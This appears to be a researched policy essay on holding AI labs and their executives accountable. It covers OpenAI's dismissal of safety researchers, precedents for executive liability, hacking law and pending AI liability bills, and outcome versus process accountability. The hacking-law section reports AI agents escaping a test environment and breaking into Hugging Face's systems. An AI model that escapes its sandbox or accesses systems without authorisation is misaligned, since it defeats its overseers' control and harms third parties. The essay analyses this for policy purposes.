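On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation and on an effort to get several labs to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

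OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry.

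Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that they acted within the company's norms at the time. It says that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside investigators during the inquiry, and that Korbak did his best to follow them. Korbak says a manager told him, but not in writing, that the company was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

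According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people outside OpenAI, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported his work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

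The letter doesn't dispute that Balesni shared material outside the company or that Wang opened the message. The disagreement is mainly over whether they had permission and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the rules were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say at least some were still changing.

Outsiders can't settle this because they haven't seen the policies, the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. They also don't know who made the final decision or whether the company disciplined other employees for similar conduct. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold personnel records and confidential messages, and the researchers have their own reputations to protect. But OpenAI could publish its rules on contact with outside evaluators without revealing anything about the three employees. Korbak and colleagues ask it to state those rules clearly.

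The dismissals could affect the remaining staff whichever account is correct. Employees who believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR may tell the next investigators as little as possible, while those who accept OpenAI's account may only become more careful with confidential files. The three researchers say the dismissals have already made their former colleagues afraid to speak, though nobody has published independent evidence of how many are afraid. The researchers also fear that OpenAI will use the case as a reason to give outside evaluators less access, despite Altman's promise in September to give them access much like an employee's.

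### Inferring motive from one case

OpenAI published the June 27 decision, which shows that fear of blame does not always lead companies to hide their mistakes. Voluntary disclosure was still not enough to inform the public, since outsiders were the first to report the wiki.

It is harder to tell why OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about the wiki, because different motives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the leaders were mainly afraid of blame and a 50% chance they thought the episode too minor to announce. If frightened leaders would have kept quiet 90% of the time and unconcerned leaders 60% of the time, the silence should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that they were mainly afraid only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but silence is similarly weak evidence of fear whenever both kinds of leader would usually say nothing.

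The speed of the Hugging Face announcement is also weak evidence of the leaders' motives. That break-in was more serious than the wiki episode, and its victim had already gone public and held evidence against OpenAI. A leader would have announced it first whether they cared about severity or about getting caught.

Internal documents could reveal more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that frightened leaders would have written an email about keeping the wiki quiet to avoid blame, and a 1% chance that unconcerned leaders would have written one that read the same way. Finding such an email would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 95%. If prosecutors searched and found nothing, the estimate would fall only to about 45%, because people who fear blame usually avoid writing that down.

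## Does personal legal liability make executives more careful?

A prosecutor who found a damning email at OpenAI would still need a law to charge the person who wrote it. American lawmakers have proposed several AI liability laws since the Hugging Face break-in, but most would make the company pay. Personal liability, meaning an individual's civil or criminal responsibility, is rarer and more controversial.

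### The argument for personal liability

Fines are often small relative to a company's turnover, so executives can treat them as an expense, as Tsetis (2026) argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Suppose launching a model early would earn a lab $1 billion but carry a 5% chance of a $2 billion fine. The expected fine is $100 million, so the company gains on average by launching early. A chief executive who might also go to prison could decide to wait.

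Giorgos Tsetis, co-founder of the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, writes that his legal responsibility for the products' safety kept him awake at night. In his experience, personal liability makes leaders worry about risks that a checklist of known tests leaves out, and gives them a reason to make sure bad news reaches them early. He wants consequences for leaders who release an AI system they know to be seriously risky, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

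Tsetis discloses that he has invested in Anthropic and xAI. His support for tougher penalties is more persuasive because they could hurt those investments, though he also thinks personal liability would give AI companies the public trust they need to grow.

He overstates how well the law protects AI executives now. American courts can already hold company officers liable for wrongs they personally take part in, and Florida is asking a court to hold Altman liable on that basis. Food and drug law, which covers supplements, goes much further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park was fined $250, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives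 of an Iowa egg company to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

### How it could make companies less safe

A company under pressure to name someone responsible may blame an employee who had little control over the decision. Executives who expect a trial may also collect signatures and consultants' reports that help their defence more than the public. The best candidates for head of safety may turn down the job if it comes with a risk of prosecution and no power to stop a launch.

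Criminal liability can also make it harder to find out what happened. In the United States, individuals can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right. An engineer who fears prosecution will probably follow a lawyer's advice to say nothing, even if no one else can explain why a test continued.

Under Tsetis's conditions, a chief executive is also safer not knowing about a serious risk, because the law punishes only leaders who knew. A law could close that gap by also punishing leaders who should have known, but it would then sometimes punish people for honest mistakes.

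### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed American company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million.

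The first chief executive to stand trial under this rule was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many companies now ask lower-level managers to certify their own parts of the accounts before the chief executive signs. These certifications can alert the chief executive to problems, and they also give the chief executive someone else to blame.

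Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied how companies manipulated their earnings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Misleading accounting estimates, such as understating how many customers would fail to pay, became less common after the Act. But companies did more real earnings management, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive who cuts useful research to meet a profit target can truthfully certify the accounts, and may do the company more lasting harm than one who manipulates an estimate.

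The Act also changed how the government oversees auditors, and the scandals had frightened executives, so the certificates may explain only part of the shift. Still, the shift is what one would expect if executives mainly avoided the conduct their signature covered. That counts against the hope that personal liability makes leaders look for problems beyond what they must certify. A lab chief who had to certify safety test results would have a strong reason to report them accurately, but less reason to order a test that might find something new.

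Another part of the Act applies regardless of what the executive knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must return any bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. Executives therefore can't avoid the penalty by staying ignorant. The penalty is also easier to justify than imprisoning someone who didn't know, because it is limited to money the executives gained while the accounts were wrong.

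### Bankers in Britain and New England

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to write down which senior manager is responsible for what. If the bank breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

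Regulators have fined few people under these rules. The most relevant case for AI is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, and regulators found that he hadn't done enough to check them. They fined him £81,620 in 2023, having already fined TSB £48.65 million. Under a similar rule, a lab chief who cited an evaluator's favourable report to defend a release would have to show that they had questioned it.

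The Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator this. Other rules had also changed since the crisis and may have contributed, and the review can't show whether banks became less likely to fail. Britain also made it a crime, with up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors didn't use that law in its first nine years, partly because it applies only after a bank has collapsed.

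Better evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own wealth if their banks failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared bankers who married before the change with those who married after it. Banks run by the later group, who had more protection, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among bankers with relatively rich wives, because those couples had the most property to protect.

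A banker's wedding date probably has little to do with talent, so this is fairly good evidence that personal losses make executives more careful. But a bank's failure was easy to trace to the person who ran it, and the bankers stood to lose money without a prosecutor having to prove what they knew.

### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is closer to what supporters of criminal liability for AI executives want. A company head who neglects specific duties, such as setting up a safety management system, faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) if a worker dies as a result. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The law took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. Smaller workplaces had until January 2024.

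This delay allows a rough comparison. The Ministry of Employment and Labor counts deaths in accidents where the employer may have broken safety rules.

| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces | Deaths at smaller workplaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by less than 2% at larger workplaces, which the law covered, and by about 19% at smaller ones, which it didn't yet cover. Most of the 12% fall in total deaths therefore came from workplaces outside the law. If the threat of prison had quickly made executives much more careful, deaths should have fallen more at the larger workplaces.

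The comparison doesn't prove that the law failed, because deaths at larger workplaces might have risen without it. Small employers may have prepared early, the government was also helping them improve safety, and construction slowed. A single disaster can also distort a year's figures, as when a fire at a battery factory killed 23 people in 2024.

Enforcement has also been slow and mostly lenient. The first chief executive sent to prison under the Act was sentenced to one year in April 2023, after a steelworker's death. Most convicted executives have received suspended sentences. A trial court sentenced the head of the battery company to 15 years in 2025, and he appealed. An executive watching the first two years of cases could reasonably have thought prison unlikely.

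Some large companies responded by appointing a chief safety officer and arguing that this person, rather than the chief executive, was legally responsible. A safety officer could save lives if given a budget and the power to stop work, but otherwise the appointment mainly gives prosecutors someone other than the chief executive to charge.

### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016 when hackers stole data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Sullivan didn't tell the FTC about the new one. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing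 a crime, and he got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Prosecutors charged Sullivan for the cover-up, not the breach, so the case gives other security chiefs a reason to report breaches without making them answer for every successful hack. Punishing concealment separately was one way to make testing worthwhile in the earlier calculations. Sullivan had organised the concealment, so he wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time and the most powerful person involved, had known about the payment and never faced charges, and the judge asked why.

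Russian hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software, which thousands of organisations then installed. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The SEC quoted internal presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues described serious weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

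Investors have a right to expect that a company's public claims match what its staff say internally. But security chiefs need to describe weaknesses bluntly to get money to fix them, and the lawsuit cited the defendant's descriptions as evidence against him. Staff at other companies could respond by correcting public claims or toning down internal warnings.

In a 2024 survey for BlackFog, a security company, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues facing personal liability had worsened their view of the job. The survey didn't measure how many good candidates turned down jobs because of the liability risk. A head of safety at an AI lab would have similar worries, and would probably ask for insurance before accepting the job.

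### Insurance and indemnity

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Delaware lets a company pay its officers' legal costs, damages and fines if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. The company can also buy insurance for its officers, even against losses it couldn't legally pay itself. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, so insurance may still cover an executive who settles first.

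Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies (those who weren't also executives) had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Executives run a greater risk because they know more and do more, but insurance pays for many of their settlements too.

Such insurance can undo the effect of a penalty. In the earlier example with outside checks, a lab chief who expected to lose 100 if blamed did best by testing more. Testing added a burden of 3 and reduced the expected loss by 4% of the penalty, so it was worthwhile only if the penalty was above 75. If insurance covered more than a quarter of the loss, the chief would do best by doing nothing.

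Insurance could encourage caution if insurers charged careless labs more or refused to cover them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the American market for directors' insurance and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Coverage for AI labs would be even harder to price, because insurers have few past accidents to learn from.

The law can limit how much insurers and employers protect executives from personal liability. Britain's financial regulators forbid insurance against the fines they impose and don't let firms pay those fines for their employees. An American appeals court has ruled that a company can't reimburse executives for bonuses they must return under Sarbanes-Oxley. Nobody can insure against prison or a ban from the industry. Prohibiting all liability insurance for executives would go too far, because innocent executives need money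 to defend themselves and careful people might refuse the job without it.

### Hacking without a human hacker

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Justice Department guidance requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

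Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, so it is hard to find a person who knowingly broke in. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That change makes a big legal difference because an employee can intend to break in, while the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a defendant with its own intentions.

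The law punishes some reckless damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer first. Robert Morris, a student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988, said he hadn't meant to damage the thousands of computers it disrupted. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had meant their agents to stay inside a test environment.

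Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't pursue such a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks prosecutors could argue that companies now know what their agents can do. He says only the first company to have such an incident could claim surprise, and there have been several since.

His argument shows recklessness better than intent. A lab that has seen agents escape knows that another could escape in the next test, but it doesn't know that a particular agent is entering a particular computer. Criminal law usually separates these mental states. People act knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly if they ignore a serious risk they know about, and negligently if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

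A civil negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical lab whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the lab's carelessness caused their loss. That would be difficult if they couldn't tell whose model was responsible, and the case could take years.

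Under strict liability, a lab would have to pay for any accident it failed to prevent, even if it had taken reasonable care. This could encourage precautions that no court or regulator had thought to require. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, and suggested giving victims a right to sue under the hacking law. Roll Call reports that he also thinks the FTC could treat some attacks as unfair business practices. But no damages award can take more from a company than it has, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so even strict liability gives a lab too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would be several times what it could pay. An executive could still fear prison in that case, although prison sentences also have an upper limit.

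### What the AI bills would change

An early version of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the largest AI models, resembled Sarbanes-Oxley. It would have required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety rules. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so critics were mostly wrong to warn that engineers could go to prison for failing to predict how people would misuse a model. But a developer who was unsure whether its safeguards were adequate might reasonably have feared that a prosecutor would later call its confidence a lie. Lawmakers removed the perjury clause that August, leaving civil penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. California's 2025 law on frontier labs, SB 53, relies on civil fines against companies.

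The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, goes furthest towards criminal liability. It would amend the hacking law to cover both operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who make them. According to a summary in the Taiwanese press by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The bill's own wording may differ from this Chinese paraphrase.

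It would usually be easy to show that a frontier lab knew its model could hack, because labs deliberately test for this. Cancelling the tests wouldn't protect a lab, since it should have known what they would show. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the lab's precautions were reasonable. That is close to an ordinary negligence standard, which is much lower than the intent that hacking law now requires and also lower than the "reckless design" Hawley spoke of when he announced his plans. Congress might accept a negligence standard for damages but consider it too low for prison sentences.

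Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, 葉 reports, but the summary assigns liability to operators and developers. Because a developer is usually a company, whether prosecutors could charge its chief executive would depend on how the bill defines "developer" and whether they could show that the executive took part in the failure. The bill's status is also unclear. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had introduced it by October 1, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they were planning to. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they had "announced" it. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

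Other proposals focus on companies. On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents harm them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says the bill aims to help injured people recover damages. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies under product liability law (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Senator Hawley (2026), *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*). The Senate Judiciary Committee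 approved it unanimously in April.

The SAFE AI Act combines company liability with regulation. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and said states could set stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hacking law, by contrast, protects labs that lacked intent. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and just one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

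An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on its safety, security and transparency. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill would help reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology, and would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic argued that companies shouldn't get near-total immunity in return for transparency.

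| Proposal | Who could be liable | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | The person who signed a false certificate, and the company | Lawmakers removed the perjury clause; governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers; unclear for executives | Announced October 1, 2026; reports differ on whether senators introduced it |
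| CLAIM Act | Developers | Draft released October 7, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Discussion draft as of December 4, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields developers from some claims | Before the legislature in April 2026 |

The Illinois bill would protect companies in the cases where damages already deter them least, because the harm may exceed what they can pay. It would also give executives more reason to publish reports on time than to prevent harm. A lab that published its reports and then negligently released a dangerous model could keep its protection, while a more careful lab that failed to publish could lose it.

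## Judging the decision process instead of the outcome

Under South Korea's workplace safety law, two executives can neglect the same duties, but one may go to prison because a worker died while the other goes unpunished.

Outcome accountability means judging people by how things turned out, while process accountability means judging how well they made the decision, given what they could have known at the time.

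In the earlier calculations, a lab should release a model with a 5% chance of hurting people but hold back one with a 30% chance. A careful chief executive who releases models with a 5% risk will hurt people one time in 20, while a reckless one who releases models with a 30% risk will cause no harm seven times in ten. Suppose the two types are equally common. After one harmful release, an observer should put the chance that the chief was reckless at 86%. After one harmless release, that chance falls only from 50% to 42%, so a good result is weak evidence that the chief was careful.

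Judging by results discourages recklessness, since the reckless chief is six times as likely to face blame for a release. But the careful chief has a 40% chance of at least one accident in ten releases. If the public treats every accident as proof of recklessness, careful people may hold back models they should release.

### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they know exactly what the decision maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and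 −0.05 when he died, though the odds were the same.

The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated decisions significantly higher when they turned out well. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each participant only one version and found the bias again among 692 people online.

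The students might have suspected the doctor knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also tested simple bets. Forty people judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A lab chief who delays a model could also be judged by the outcome if a rival releases a similar one without trouble.

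Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence when outsiders don't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive them. A lab that keeps no record of its decisions therefore leaves the public little choice but to judge it by results.

### When having to explain a decision helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to explain themselves. People are most self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reach their conclusions, and have a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of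 accountability don't improve judgement.

An earlier experiment shows why timing and audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some thought their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their opinions towards the listener's. Those who expected a listener with unknown politics thought about the issues in more complex ways, as long as they hadn't yet taken a position. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

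A head of safety who knows the chief executive wants to launch may come to favour reasons for launching. An inquiry after an accident comes too late to improve the decision, and it gives everyone involved a reason to defend what they did. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which decision makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A chief executive who receives a bad test result after announcing a launch date is in a similar position.

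But complex thinking about capital punishment isn't the same as a good decision about a dangerous model. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability can also make people more easily distracted by low-value information. In a simulated meeting in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability could lead advertising agency staff to emphasise what their key constituencies would accept over what was most accurate.

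Aleksovska and colleagues are more positive. Their review of 266 experiments, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, found many benefits for individual decisions, though they warn that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. Laboratory studies may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that most of these studies left participants guessing which procedures their evaluators would approve of. Employees usually know which procedures their evaluators want.

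### Forecasters judged on accuracy

Outcome accountability did better than process accountability in a forecasting tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, trained 1,850 people in forecasting and gave them up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. They randomly assigned forecasters to be judged only on accuracy, only on process, or equally on both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's written explanations, and half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

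The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The accuracy group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, and the accuracy group's lead over the process group grew over time. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and forecasters in the mixed group did about as well as those in the accuracy group.

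Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations than accuracy accountability. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the mixed group and 8.2% from the accuracy group. For all three groups, about 85% of the changes made the reader more accurate. Persuasiveness matters in an AI lab because the head of safety has to convince other people as well as be right.

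Some of the accuracy group's advantage may have come from better feedback. Its members received accuracy scores throughout the tournament, while the process group saw how events turned out but got detailed accuracy scores only at the end.

Lab chiefs also can't learn from results as quickly as these forecasters did. A chief who takes a 1% risk of serious harm with each release has about a 90% chance of causing no serious harm in ten releases. A chief who takes a 5% risk still has about a 60% chance, so a clean record gives outsiders only weak evidence of how much risk a chief takes. But a lab could forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards, and learn from those.

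### The risk of box-ticking

The main objection to process accountability is that people will follow the procedure and stop thinking about the danger. Patil and colleagues warn that familiar procedures protect employees from blame, because after a failure they can say they followed the rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance.

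How much people worry about this depends partly on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe research in which American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for corporate managers, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. Each side was more forgiving when people it trusted had manipulated their results, and blamed the system for driving them to it. People who distrust AI companies will probably also dismiss a lab's paperwork, perhaps rightly.

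But people can manipulate outcome measures too. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Judging people by outcomes can also discredit those who give useful warnings. If the head of safety predicts an accident and the lab prevents it by fixing the model, the prediction looks wrong.

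Tetlock and Mellers discuss judging people on both process and outcome. Some financial firms reward traders for profits but limit the risks they may take, and a trader who breaks the limits can be fired even if the trades made a lot of money. An AI lab could similarly reward its chief executive for a successful model only if the release had followed the lab's safety rules.

Courts can also decide that a standard procedure isn't good enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not providing a working radio, although tugs commonly sailed without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A lab that defends weak testing by saying its rivals do the same could lose in court for the same reason.

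### A written release decision

Suppose the chief executive whose weapons tests were inconclusive decides to release the model on June 1, with filters that block dangerous requests. Before the release, the executive writes down the reasons and gives an outside auditor a copy, so that nobody can quietly change them later. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | What an outsider could check |
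|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 5% chance that the model helps someone cause serious harm within a year | Whether the estimate fits the test results |
| Smaller forecast | 20% chance that outside testers find a reliable way past the filters within 30 days | Whether they did, and whether the lab's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time |
| Evidence that would change the decision | Restrict access if testers get answers to more than 10 of 100 forbidden requests | Whether the lab restricted access when this happened |
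| Dissent | The head of safety puts the risk at 12% and wants three more weeks of testing | Whether the head of safety confirms this, and how the chief replied |
| Review | July 1, by someone who took no part in the decision | Whether it took place on time and what changed |

In the earlier example, the lab should release a model only if the risk is below about 9%. The two estimates fall on either side of that limit, so a reader can see that the disagreement affects the release decision and look for the evidence behind it.

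If testers get answers to 25 forbidden requests in mid-June and the chief does nothing, the auditor can criticise the chief even if nobody gets hurt. If the filters hold up but someone still uses the model to hurt people in September, the harm alone doesn't show that the decision was bad. Investigators would have to ask whether 5% was a reasonable estimate in May, and whether the chief had a good answer to the head of safety.

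An outsider can't check whether the chief believed the 5%. A chief who wants to launch could pick any number below 9%, or set the limit for restricting access so high that testers will never reach it. Asking several people for separate estimates before they see the chief's would make this kind of manipulation harder. The auditor could also choose the reviewer at random after receiving the record, so that nobody could tailor it to a particular reviewer.

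Publishing the whole record immediately might make people write more blandly, much as Federal Reserve officials asked fewer questions once they expected their words to be published. The auditor could instead publish the dates and the smaller forecasts, and keep the dissent confidential unless there is a serious accident.

### Safety cases

A safety case makes a similar argument in more detail. The developer states a claim, such as that a model can't significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and divides it into smaller claims with evidence for each. One might be that the model lacks the knowledge, and another that the filters would stop it from sharing what it does know. Reviewers can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and challenge it. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Kierans and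 colleagues think developers can adapt the method to AI.

Safety cases can become box-ticking too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. A lab that has already decided to release a model could make the same mistake. Reviewers should look for evidence that someone seriously tried to prove the safety case wrong.

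### The business judgment rule

American courts already judge company directors largely by process. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court generally won't hold directors liable for a decision that loses money. Without this protection, directors might avoid risks that shareholders would want them to take.

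A good result doesn't necessarily protect directors who decided carelessly. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, when its shares had been trading at about $38. They decided in a two-hour meeting, based mostly on a 20-minute presentation, and had not read the agreement. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Afterwards, boards became more likely to pay bankers for a written opinion that a price was fair. Such an opinion can give directors useful information, but they can also show it to a court as evidence that they decided carefully.

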